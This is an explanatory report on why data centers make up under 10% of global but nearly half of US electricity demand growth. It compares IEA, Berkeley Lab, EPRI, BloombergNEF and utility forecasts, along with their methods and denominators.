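# Data centers' share of growth in global and US electricity demand

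## How can data centers be under 10% of global demand growth and nearly half of US growth?

Data centers are buildings that house servers, storage drives and network equipment, along with the cooling and backup power that keep the machines running. Websites, cloud software and artificial intelligence (AI) depend on data centers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, estimates that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total.

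The IEA's special report *Energy and AI* (April 2025) projects that data centers will account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity demand up to 2030. Its chapter *Energy demand from AI* puts their share of global growth between 2024 and 2030 at less than 10%.

Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. World electricity demand is rising by thousands of terawatt-hours, mostly in China and other emerging economies. US demand is rising by a few hundred, after years of little growth. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, a chapter of its February 2026 forecast, describes 15 years of stagnation across advanced economies and implies that US demand grew by less than 1% a year over the past decade. Because the US increase is so small, data centers make up a large part of it, even though the same load would barely register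 in China's total.

### Shares and units

People often mix up the following terms, and most of the confusion about data centers and electricity starts there.

- Share of demand growth is the increase in data centers' electricity use over a period, divided by the increase in all electricity use over the same period. If a country's total rises by 100 units and its data centers account for 20 of them, the share is 20%.
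- Share of total demand is data centers' electricity use in one year divided by all electricity use in that year. For the world in 2024 it was about 1.5%.
- A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a quantity of energy, one billion kilowatt-hours. Japan uses a little under 945 TWh in a year.
- A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of power, and one GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh. The highest demand that Texas's main grid had ever recorded, as of early 2026, was 85 GW.

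Data centers use less energy than their capacity in GW implies, because equipment rarely runs at full power. The world's data centers had 97 GW of installed capacity in 2024. At full power all year, they would have used about 850 TWh. They used 416 TWh, so their utilization rate (average power drawn divided by capacity) was 49%. Multiplying the gigawatts of new data centers reported in a headline by 8.76 to get TWh per year therefore gives about twice the energy they are likely to use.

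Data centers' share of growth also depends on what happens to other uses of electricity, because total growth is a net figure. If data centers add 10 TWh in a country where factories cut their use by 5 TWh, total demand rises by 5 TWh, and the data centers' share of growth is 200%. A high share can therefore reflect falling demand elsewhere as well as rising demand from data centers.

### How the IEA makes its projection

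The IEA estimates data centers' electricity use from the computers in them rather than from the buildings. Its key input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, including both past shipments and industry projections. The shipment figures come from the market research firm IDC, and the IEA compares them with data from other analysts. The annex to the IEA's April 2026 follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, contains the full calculation, which follows a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, developed over two decades.

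From shipments and typical lifetimes the modelers work out how many servers are running. Each server draws some power even when idle, and more as it gets busier:

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

A hypothetical AI server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 8 at most, and is busy half the time, averages 5 kilowatts, or 43,800 kilowatt-hours a year. The modelers add the electricity used by storage drives and network equipment, then multiply by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. The world average was 1.41 in 2024, so the hypothetical server accounts for about 62,000 kilowatt-hours of grid electricity a year. Worldwide, computing equipment used 295 TWh, which multiplied by 1.41 gives the 416 TWh total.

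The IEA then divides world capacity among regions. It relies mainly on IDC's regional breakdown, which it refines using indicators of how digital each economy is, local data center market revenues and project databases. An error in this split would change the US share but not the global share. The IEA also applies US estimates of server lifetimes and power draw worldwide.

The Base Case is the central projection. Three sensitivity cases vary its assumptions, and their projections differ widely by 2035. The table shows data centers' worldwide electricity use in TWh.

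| Case | Main assumption | 2035, in the 2025 report | 2030, in the 2026 annex | 2035, in the 2026 annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Industry projections of server shipments, with present constraints | about 1,200 | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, fewer bottlenecks | over 1,700 | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services, more efficient hardware and software | about 970 | 868 | 1,013 |
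| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | about 700 | 833 | 942 |

The 2026 annex gives 942 TWh for the Headwinds case in 2035, but the main text of the same report still gives 700 TWh as the bottom of the range. The lower number may be left over from the 2025 edition. The discrepancy doesn't affect the shares to 2030, where the cases are much closer together.

These totals cover all electricity used by data centers, so AI's share of US growth is smaller than data centers' share of nearly half. In the 2025 Base Case, accelerated servers (those with graphics processors or other specialized chips, used mainly for AI) account for almost half of the increase in data centers' electricity use to 2030. Conventional servers account for about a fifth, and cooling, storage and other equipment account for the rest.

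### The global share

In the IEA's Base Case, data centers' global electricity use rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030, an increase of about 530 TWh. If that is less than 10% of global demand growth, total growth must exceed about 5,300 TWh. This threshold is a calculation from the IEA's rounded numbers, not an IEA forecast.

In its February 2026 forecast, the IEA expects world electricity consumption to rise by 5,400 TWh, from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. The Base Case adds 460 TWh of data center use over the same period, or 8.5% of the increase. The share is also 8.5% if measured from 2024. The total increase is then about 6,200 TWh, based on the IEA's estimate that world demand grew by 3% in 2025. These percentages are calculated here from two separate IEA publications, so the decimal may not be accurate, but both are comfortably under 10%.

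Data centers' share of global demand growth also stays below 10% in the other cases. If the Lift-Off figure for 2030 replaces the Base Case figure and all other demand stays the same, the calculated share for 2025 to 2030 is 9.6%. With the Headwinds figure, it is 6.6%. The IEA's summary of its 2025 report gives the share as "around one-tenth", while the demand chapter gives "less than 10%", a difference due to rounding.

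The IEA expects industrial motors, air conditioning in homes and offices, and electric vehicles each to add more to global electricity demand by 2030 than data centers. In the February forecast, transport accounts for more than 10% of world growth from 2025 to 2030, which works out to over 540 TWh, mostly from electric vehicles. Buildings account for 49%, but the IEA includes data centers in that sector. Cooling, data centers and heat pumps together make up almost half of the growth in buildings. Subtracting data centers leaves roughly 800 TWh for cooling and heat pumps, also by calculation.

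The world is adding about 1,100 TWh of electricity demand a year. All the demand that data centers add between 2025 and 2030 equals about five months of that global growth.

### The US share

In the 2025 Base Case, US data centers use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. If that is nearly half of the growth in US demand, the total growth must be about 500 TWh, which leaves about 260 TWh for all other uses over the six years.

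The IEA's February 2026 forecast supports the estimate of 500 TWh for US demand growth from 2024 to 2030. The IEA expects US demand to grow by more than 420 TWh from 2025 to 2030, at close to 2% a year. Those figures imply a US total somewhat above 4,000 TWh in 2025. The IEA puts growth in 2025 at 2.1%, which is between 80 and 95 TWh on that base. Adding this to the growth expected from 2025 to 2030 gives a little over 500 TWh.

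The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* puts US data center consumption at 183 TWh in 2024, 224 TWh in 2025 and 426 TWh in 2030. The increase from 2025 to 2030 is 202 TWh, or 48% of the 420 TWh growth in total US demand. This is consistent with the IEA's figure of "about 50%" for the same period.

Data centers account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity demand but a much smaller share of total demand. On the same figures, that share rises from about 5% in 2025 to about 9% in 2030.

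The small denominator also makes the US share sensitive to forecast errors. If growth outside data centers came in 100 TWh lower than expected, perhaps because a few planned factories never opened, the US share would rise from 48% to 60% with no change in data center growth. Taking the same 100 TWh out of world growth would raise the global share only from 10.0% to 10.2%. An error in the numerator could also shift the US share. If the IEA's regional split placed 25 TWh too little of the new data center use in the United States, the corrected share would be just over 50%, up from 48%.

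### What links the two figures

A short identity connects them:

US share = global share × (US part of data center growth ÷ US part of all demand growth)

The United States accounts for 240 of the 530 TWh that data centers add worldwide (45%), but only about 500 of the 5,300 TWh of all new demand (9%). Data centers' share of demand growth is therefore about five times as high in the US as it is globally (10% × 45% ÷ 9% = 50%). The same calculation for both sets of IEA figures is below. Asterisks mark numbers calculated here; the others are the IEA's.

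| | 2025 report, 2024–2030 | 2026 publications, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Data center growth, world | 530 TWh* | 460 TWh* |
| All demand growth, world | over 5,300 TWh* | 5,400 TWh* |
| Global share | under 10% | 8.5%* |
| Data center growth, US | about 240 TWh | 202 TWh* |
| All demand growth, US | about 500 TWh* | over 420 TWh |
| US part of data center growth | 45%* | 44%* |
| US part of all demand growth | about 9%* | 8%* |
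| US share | nearly half | about 50% |

The identity holds for any numbers, so it is not independent evidence that either share is correct. But it helps explain the gap between them. The United States accounts for a very large part of the world's new data centers but only a small part of its new electricity demand.

The global share is also an average of the regional shares, weighted by each region's part of global demand growth. On the 2026 figures, US data centers contribute 3.7 percentage points of the 8.5% global share, and data centers elsewhere contribute 4.8. Outside the United States, data centers make up about 5% of demand growth. These figures are all calculated, but they are consistent with the IEA's own regional results of about 5% in emerging and developing economies and more than 20% in advanced economies.

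China is the most useful comparison because its data centers are growing faster than those of the United States in percentage terms. The 2025 Base Case projects that their electricity use will rise by 170%, or about 175 TWh, by 2030. But China's total demand is growing by about 2,600 TWh between 2025 and 2030, which is close to half of the world's increase and about as much electricity as the whole European Union uses now. Chinese data centers add 160 TWh over those five years, a calculated 6% of the country's growth. The increase in US data center demand would be about 8% of China's total growth.

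Data centers can also account for a large share of growth because a country's other electricity use is nearly flat, as in Japan. In the IEA press release *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, which accompanied the agency's 2025 report, executive director Fatih Birol said that data centers would account for more than half of Japan's demand growth. That share is higher than the American one, but the increase behind it is only about 15 TWh, one-sixteenth of the US increase. For 15 TWh to be more than half of growth, Japan's total demand must grow by less than 30 TWh in six years. The US share is high partly because data center demand is growing quickly and partly because other demand is growing slowly.

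### What the IEA has revised since

The IEA has revisited these projections several times, and the two shares have hardly changed. *Electricity 2026*, the annual forecast behind several of the checks above, came out in February 2026. Its summary, *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, projects that data centers will drive around half of the increase in US demand. That figure covers 2025–2030, while the "nearly half" published in 2025 covers 2024–2030, so the two are not exactly comparable, but nothing suggests a real change between them.

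*Key Questions on Energy and AI* followed in April. Its Base Case projects that data centers' electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030 (945 in the data tables), almost the same 2030 figure as in the projection a year earlier. The IEA puts data centers' share of global demand growth at "slightly less than 10%".

The IEA left its Base Case alone despite heavy investment in data centers, because builders cannot get parts or power fast enough. Large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected a further 75% increase in 2026. But transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take about five, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. The tightest limit may be memory chips. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that production of the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need can support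 at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the pace the Base Case already assumes. These supply limits also led the agency to move its Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case in the near term. After 2030, as factories and grids catch up, it sees room for data centers to use more electricity than it projected.

That argument is reasonable for the world total, where chip supply sets a limit. It is weaker for the US share, because a worldwide memory shortage limits how many servers exist but doesn't determine which country gets them.

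Forecast growth in global demand, the denominator of data centers' global share, has also been steady. The IEA's mid-year update, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026, the same as the average annual rate in the agency's February forecast, despite war in the Middle East disrupting gas markets.

The newest projections come from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on November 19, 2026, which includes data centers in its scenarios. Evans (2026) reported in the Carbon Brief article *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* that the main scenarios had changed little from the year before. This makes a large change in either share less likely, but one is still possible for the United States, where a revision of 100 TWh would barely change the world total but would move the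 national share by several percentage points.

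## Why do the main US estimates give different shares?

Estimates of data centers' share of US electricity demand growth to 2030 range from 33% to about 70%, and the IEA's estimate is "nearly half". Some forecasters count data centers from the servers that manufacturers ship, and others from the buildings that developers plan. They disagree even more about how much electricity everything else will use, so a forecaster who expects a lot of new data center demand can still arrive at a low share if they expect other demand to grow a lot too.

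### Counting servers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) developed the method behind the IEA's projection, but its own projection is much higher. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. The lab published the report in June to replace one from December 2024, whose projections stopped at 2028.

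The calculation broadly follows the IEA's steps, starting with shipments. Based on forecasts from IDC, which also supplies the IEA, annual server shipments are projected to rise from 5.9 million in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030. The 2030 figure extends IDC's server forecast by a year. Shipments of AI accelerators, the specialized chips inside AI servers, are projected to rise from about 7 million to 19 million. About three-quarters of the accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia. The rest are custom chips that companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own use.

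In the Reference Case, the central projection, AI servers stay in use for five years. With that lifespan, their number grows from about 4 million in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030, while the number of conventional servers grows much less, to about 30 million.

To estimate the power each server draws, Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilization for servers that train AI models. They assume only 20% by 2030 for servers that answer users' queries (inference), because companies need enough of these servers for the busiest hours. An idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, so a hypothetical 10-kilowatt server that draws 7 kilowatts when working would average 6 kilowatts in training and 3 in inference.

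The modelers expect average US power usage effectiveness to fall from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030, because new AI data centers with liquid cooling run at about 1.14. They expect AI servers, not counting cooling, to use 55% of data centers' electricity in 2030.

| Scenario | Change from the Reference Case | Use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | None | 649 |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 |
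| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization both 30% instead of 20% | 782 |
| Compounded Uncertainty, low | Every uncertain input at its lowest value | 521 |
| Compounded Uncertainty, high | Every uncertain input at its highest value | 843 |

The High Inference Energy scenario adds 133 TWh by changing inference utilization and idle power by ten percentage points each, and there is little good data on either input. Smith and colleagues cut their assumption for inference utilization from 40% to 20% after talking to industry experts, and they acknowledge that no verifiable measurements confirm the lower figure. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support the 20% figure for idle power, but some experts thought idle power could reach 50% in commercial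 data centers, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly.

Shorter server lifetimes reduce electricity use in the Low Accelerator Lifetime scenario because the model holds shipments constant, so companies don't replace servers that retire early. If they did, the reduction would be smaller.

Another weakness is that IDC and the Reference Case both use IDC's worldwide total for custom chips as the US forecast, even though Google, for one, sells computing time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The resulting error is probably modest. In the High ASIC scenario, 15% more custom chips add 15 TWh, which suggests that custom chips account for about 100 TWh in 2030. If a third of them were abroad, the US projection would fall by about 33 TWh, or 5%.

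The shipment forecasts are a bigger uncertainty. Analysts can see only six months to two years ahead from orders. IDC has cut its forecast of 2030 accelerator shipments by as much as half since the lab's previous report, yet its revenue forecasts have risen, because the market is moving to fewer, more powerful chips. The model also doesn't test whether the grid could supply all these servers.

The IEA's estimate for 2024 is nearly the same, at 183 TWh, but its projection for 2030 is only 426 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different shipment forecasts, as the IEA published its projection in early 2025 and theirs uses data from late that year. Newer data can't fully explain the gap, though, because the IEA kept its projection almost unchanged in April 2026.

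Berkeley Lab's US projection is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's world total. If US data centers used 649 of the 945 TWh that the IEA projects for data centers worldwide in 2030, those in all other countries would use 296 TWh, only 35 TWh more than in 2025. The IEA expects China alone to add 160 TWh. If Berkeley Lab is right about the United States and the IEA is right about everywhere else, data centers' share of global demand growth from 2025 to 2030 would be about 12% instead of under 10%.

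### Counting projects

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, bases its estimates on data center projects instead. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) uses state-level data on data centers operating, under construction and announced. It has three scenarios, with different assumptions about how many projects will be running by 2030. The completion rates below come from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

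| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

Data centers use roughly 380 TWh in 2030 in the Low scenario and 790 TWh in the High one. The range is wide because the completion rates are judgments. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, quoted Wilson as seeing "a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed". Marshall also cited the research firm Sightline Climate's estimate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may open late or not at all.

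EPRI's 2026 range for data center demand in 2030 is 55% to 60% higher than its 2024 range. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge in announcements and construction over the previous 18 months, but it also changed its method. *Powering Data Centers* (2024) assumed that demand would grow by 6%, 12% or 18% a year from about 160 TWh in 2023, which gives roughly 240 to 510 TWh in 2030. It did not extrapolate from developers' applications to utilities, because many were duplicates or speculative. The 2026 scenarios rely on lists of projects, discounted by completion rates, so some of the increase may reflect the new method.

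EPRI also seems to expect data centers to use their capacity more fully by 2030. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on the same scenarios, puts the nominal capacity of US data centers' computing equipment at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. EPRI's energy figures imply an average draw, including cooling, of roughly 50% to 60% of that capacity in 2024, rising by 2030 to 77% in the Low scenario and 68% in the High one. If the ratio stayed at 55%, demand in the High scenario would be about 640 TWh in 2030 instead of 790.

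These different measures of capacity make headline figures in gigawatts hard to compare. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) gives EPRI's High scenario as 94 GW, which is close to the average power draw, while the brief gives 132 GW of nominal capacity for the same scenario. Berkeley Lab's Reference Case has a lower energy total than that scenario but corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections, because the lab assumes that data centers use only half of the connection capacity they request.

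The energy totals also differ in coverage, because EPRI counts cryptocurrency mining and Berkeley Lab does not. Even with mining included, EPRI's estimate for 2024 is 177 to 192 TWh, no higher than Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh.

### Checking one method against the other

A shipment-based model is limited to equipment that factories can make, but the modeler has to estimate how much of it goes to each country. A project-based model starts with locations, but many of the projects may never open. A London Economics study cited by WRI, an environmental research institute, compared the two. It found that the United States would have to buy 90% of the world's semiconductor output for five years to fill every data center announced for 2030. That is implausible, so a forecaster has to discount the project list heavily.

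In July 2026 the energy research firm BloombergNEF published forecasts based on both methods. The base case in its *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) uses the list of projects and reaches 118 GW of US data center capacity in 2030, up 52% from the firm's forecast seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that data centers would then use around 12% of US electricity, almost the same as Berkeley Lab's figure.

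In a second scenario, based on expected sales of AI chips, the world adds as much as 325 GW of data center capacity between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW (about 64%) in the United States. According to Utility Dive, this scenario is 42 GW above the base case in 2030. BloombergNEF treats this scenario as an upper bound because it expects a shortage of power to slow construction. The 64% US share supports the suspicion that Berkeley Lab's figure of 100% for custom chips is too high.

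In the London Economics study, chip supply falls short of the announced projects. BloombergNEF first removes the projects it considers unlikely, so in its forecast chip sales exceed what developers can build data centers for. Neither method consistently gives the higher estimate, and the result depends on how the forecaster treats limits on chips and power.

### Why a larger estimate can give a smaller share

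Data centers' share of growth depends on how much their electricity use increases, so the starting level matters as well as the final one. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* projects that US data centers will use 728 TWh in 2030, well above Berkeley Lab's figure. But it starts from 366 TWh in 2025, so the increase is 362 TWh. Berkeley Lab's growth rates imply a larger increase, 415 TWh, from about 234 TWh in 2025. The Energy Institute, a professional body, estimates 2025 use at nearly 313 TWh, according to Canary Media. Although 2025 is already over, the highest of these estimates for that year is more than 50% above the lowest.

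The forecast for all other electricity use affects the share even more. Berkeley Lab expects US data centers to add 457 TWh from 2024 to 2030, nearly twice the IEA's 240 TWh, yet Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers account for only 33% of the growth in US demand. They took total US electricity use in 2030 from a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which compiles the forecasts of utilities and grid operators, and subtracted their own figure for data centers. That leaves 926 TWh of growth in all other uses, compared with about 260 TWh in the IEA's projection.

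The table shows data centers' share of US electricity demand growth from 2024 to 2030 for each combination of data center forecast and figure for growth in other demand.

| | Other uses add about 260 TWh (from the IEA) | Other uses add 926 TWh (from NERC and Berkeley Lab) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers add 240 TWh (IEA) | 48% | 21% |
| Data centers add 457 TWh (Berkeley Lab) | 64% | 33% |

Berkeley Lab published the 33% share. The 48% corresponds to the IEA's "nearly half", but it isn't independent confirmation, because the 260 TWh used to calculate it was derived from the IEA's share. The 21% and 64% are this report's own calculations. Switching the figure for other growth changes the share by about 30 percentage points, while switching the data center forecast changes it by 12 to 16.

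A photo caption in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts data centers' share of demand growth over the next five years at "more than 40 percent". The article covers the Berkeley Lab report, but the caption's figure conflicts with the lab's 33%. The caption's only attribution is to "researchers", and the figure probably comes from an earlier source. The caption also puts data centers' current share of electricity use at 4.5%, as Marshall's February article on EPRI did, while Berkeley Lab's figure for 2024 is 4.7%.

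### Which figure for other growth is more plausible?

The 926 TWh of growth outside data centers looks too high. It would require that electricity use to grow by about 3.6% a year, when total US demand, including data centers, grew by 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. Smith and colleagues got the figure by subtracting their data center projection from NERC's total, which they point out is valid only if NERC's total includes the same amount of data center demand. If utilities expect more, some data center growth ends up in the 926 TWh. For example, with another 150 TWh of data center growth inside the same NERC total, the share would be 44% instead of 33%. Berkeley Lab's range of 521 to 843 TWh gives shares of 24% to 47% of that total.

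EPRI projects that total US load will grow by 2% a year in its Low scenario and 3.6% in its High one. It compares these rates with growth from 2019 to 2024, which suggests a 2024 base year, and Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* describes them as running through 2030. From about 4,100 TWh in 2024, total load would grow over those six years by roughly 520 TWh in the Low scenario and 970 TWh in the High one. Data centers, starting from 184 TWh, would add about 196 TWh and 606 TWh respectively, which implies that they account for 38% of growth in the Low scenario and 63% in the High one.

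These shares are approximate. EPRI's figures of 9% and 17% of US electricity in 2030 fit better with a 2024 total of about 3,900 TWh. Using that total would raise data centers' shares of growth to 40% and 66%. With either total, uses other than data centers add 300 to 360 TWh, which is much closer to the IEA's 260 TWh than to Berkeley Lab's 926 TWh.

The consulting firm McKinsey also expects little growth outside data centers. It projects that data centers will add about 450 TWh from 2025 to 2030 and all other uses about 205 TWh, so data centers account for about 70% of the growth. McKinsey's data center increase is close to Berkeley Lab's, but McKinsey's share is more than twice as high.

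If other uses add 260 to 360 TWh from 2024 to 2030, data centers account for 40% to 48% of growth under the IEA's data center forecast and 56% to 64% under Berkeley Lab's. Berkeley Lab's 33% is based on a higher figure for growth in other uses, so it is weak evidence against the IEA's "nearly half".

Demand from other sources could grow more than these forecasters expect, especially if people switch to electric vehicles faster. In EPRI's 2024 scenarios, total US demand rose by 30% to 46% between 2020 and 2035. Electric transport accounted for more than half of that growth, and data centers for only 6% to 25%. Those scenarios assumed that the tax incentives in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 would remain in place, but Congress has since curtailed many of those for clean power.

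## How far can the forecasts of utilities and grid operators be trusted?

Utilities and grid operators (the bodies that run regional transmission grids) expect much faster growth in US electricity demand than the IEA does. In their forecasts, data centers account for about 55% of the growth in peak load from 2025 to 2030. They are probably right that data centers are the largest source of growth, but they seem to overstate data center growth by about 25 GW. Correcting for that lowers the data center share only to about 45%, because total growth shrinks too.

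These forecasts also lie behind some of the shares already discussed, such as Berkeley Lab's 33%, which depends on NERC's national total.

### From a request to a forecast

Utilities have long forecast demand from homes and small businesses with statistical methods based on past use. Those methods don't work for a data center whose load is as large as a town's, so forecasters start from what developers tell them. A developer who wants to connect a site files an interconnection request for a certain number of megawatts, and the utility decides how much of it to include in the forecast.

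Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a study by the consulting firm Grid Strategies, list what the forecaster has to estimate: whether the project will open, when, how quickly its load will ramp up, how high that load will go, and how much energy it will use over a year. (John D. Wilson, the lead author, is not the Wilson of the EPRI study.) A simple version of the calculation for peak load is:

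load in a given year = requested capacity × chance of opening × share of the request drawn × share of ramp-up completed

A hypothetical project requests 1,000 megawatts. It has a 50% chance of opening, would draw 80% of what it requested, and would be 60% of the way through its ramp-up by 2030. The utility should therefore count 240 megawatts for that year rather than the full 1,000 requested.

Utilities often choose these weights by judgment. Georgia Power's model allows for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, cancel, or use less power than expected. But nobody has a long record of how such projects turn out. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) treats this as a central problem.

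Utilities and grid operators usually forecast peak load in gigawatts because planners need enough power plants and lines to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year. They can't work out that demand from an annual total in TWh alone.

### Adding the forecasts up

Utilities and grid operators send their forecasts to NERC for its yearly Long-Term Reliability Assessment and to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on Form 714, the main source for the Grid Strategies study. FERC publishes no national total and doesn't appear to check the filings for accuracy. Some planning areas lie inside others, so a simple sum would count their load twice. Some filings also use the wrong units. Wilson and colleagues corrected for these problems using their own judgment.

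Utilities and grid operators expect the national summer peak to rise by 166 GW, from 829 GW in 2025 to 995 GW in 2030. Data centers account for about 90 GW of that increase, or roughly 55%. Factories account for about 30 GW, oil, gas and mining for 10 GW, and everything else, including electric vehicles and heating, for 30 GW. These figures are rounded and don't add up exactly to the total. No public utility forecast separates AI from other computing, so the 55% covers all data centers.

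The equivalent five-year forecast was 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023 and 64 GW in 2024. The jump to 166 GW was less sudden than it looks from these figures, because the 2024 one covers only the FERC filings. Later updates from utilities had already raised that year's total to 127 GW, so the final increase was about 30%. At the end of August 2026, the 2025 edition was still the latest in *Load Growth Forecast Reports*, Grid Strategies' list of its annual studies.

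The national total depends heavily on a few regions. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, accounts for 53 GW of the 166 GW. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, accounts for 30 GW, and the Southwest Power Pool in the central US for 24 GW.

NERC's total also depends on what each region submits. For the 2026 assessment, ERCOT (2026) first submitted a placeholder that combined its basic forecast with the previous year's numbers for large customers, and planned to replace it in September.

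### Testing the 90 GW

Wilson and colleagues compared the utilities' 90 GW of data center growth with two outside benchmarks. In mid-2024, the investment bank TD Cowen used expected chip shipments to project that data centers would need 65 GW of new power by 2030. The tracking service Cleanview listed projects totaling about 60 GW as opening from 2025 to 2029.

The table shows the effect on data centers' share if all other growth stays at 76 GW.

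| Source of data center figure | Data center growth (GW) | All growth (GW) | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities and grid operators | 90 | 166 | 54% |
| Chip shipments (TD Cowen) | 65 | 141 | 46% |
| Scheduled projects (Cleanview) | 60 | 136 | 44% |

The other 76 GW may be too high as well. It includes 8 GW for hydrogen production in Texas, which depends partly on federal policy. Without the hydrogen, the share based on chip shipments would be 49%.

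Neither benchmark is very strong. TD Cowen's projection is more than a year older than the forecasts it is used to test. Cleanview's 60 GW may leave out some projects, but it also counts every listed project at full capacity, with no allowance for ramp-up. BloombergNEF's newer base case puts US data center capacity at 118 GW in 2030. Subtracting EPRI's estimate of 35 to 44 GW for 2024 leaves 74 to 83 GW of new capacity, though peak load would grow by less. The utilities' forecasts could therefore be too high by less than 25 GW.

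### Converting energy into grid capacity

Berkeley Lab's projection provides another check on these forecasts. It puts data centers' electricity use at 649 TWh in 2030. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average draw of 74 GW, half of the lab's 148 GW figure for grid connections.

Peak load, the highest power actually drawn, falls between those two numbers. Average power divided by peak load is called the load factor. It was 82% in 2024 for large data centers served by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Duke Energy plans for 80%, and the table uses that figure. Everything below the table's first row is calculated.

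| Berkeley Lab's Reference Case | Total in 2030 | Increase from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used in a year | 649 TWh | 415 TWh |
| Average power | 74 GW | 47 GW |
| Peak load, at an 80% load factor | 93 GW | 59 GW |
| Grid connections, at 50% utilization | 148 GW | 95 GW |

The 59 GW increase in peak load is close to both of Grid Strategies' benchmarks, while the 95 GW increase in connections is close to the utilities' 90 GW. This could be a coincidence, or it could be because many utilities treated the capacity that customers request as the load they will draw.

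The utilities' energy forecasts look less reliable than their peak forecasts. Wilson and colleagues calculate that under the energy forecasts, electricity use would grow by 5.7% a year, adding 1,394 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or 1,256 TWh without an update from the Southwest Power Pool. The IEA expects growth of only about 420 TWh over the same years.

The forecast growth of 1,394 TWh a year averages 159 GW, or 96% of the 166 GW growth in peak load. For the US grid as a whole, average load is about 60% of peak load. New demand outside the summer peak can raise the ratio, as electric heating does in New York, but Wilson and colleagues suspect that some forecasters assume data centers run at nearly full power all year. ERCOT's forecast is the most extreme of the large ones, with energy use rising by 498 TWh, an average of 57 GW, while peak load rises by only 53 GW. That increase in Texas alone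 exceeds the growth the IEA expects for the entire country.

### Why requests exceed demand

A developer looking for the fastest connection may apply to several utilities but build only one data center. Each utility can have good reason to take the request seriously, so the double counting appears only when someone adds their forecasts together. Other developers request power before they have a customer or financing, because a place in the queue is valuable.

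Texas has the largest known queue of such requests. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) puts ERCOT's queue at 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, and cites experts who think a substantial portion is speculative or duplicated. The data center requests, roughly 427 GW, are nearly three times the connections that Berkeley Lab's projection implies for the whole United States. According to ERCOT, in April 2026 developers had submitted no engineering studies for 321 GW of the 446 GW then in the queue.

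Projects that do open take years to reach full load. By August 2026, seventeen large sites in Texas, mostly data centers, had passed every step except final approval. Together they would draw 6.6 GW at their peak, after ramping up over about five years. Even if that total is right, a forecast that counts all 6.6 GW in the opening year counts much of the demand too early, which is enough to distort estimates of data centers' share of growth to 2030.

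Some approved capacity may never be used. By July 2026 ERCOT had approved large loads to draw 9.5 GW, but the individual peaks it measured at those sites that month totaled only 4.4 GW, or 46%. Their combined peak was lower, because the sites don't all peak at once. The gap is smaller when measured by each site's highest load ever, which totaled 5.9 GW of the 9.1 GW approved by April. These figures include cryptocurrency mines and factories, and some of the missing load is probably still ramping up, so 46% is not a final utilization rate for data centers.

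Another problem is that few utilities account for shortages of power plants and transmission lines in their forecasts. The consulting firm Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connections in Texas will lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*).

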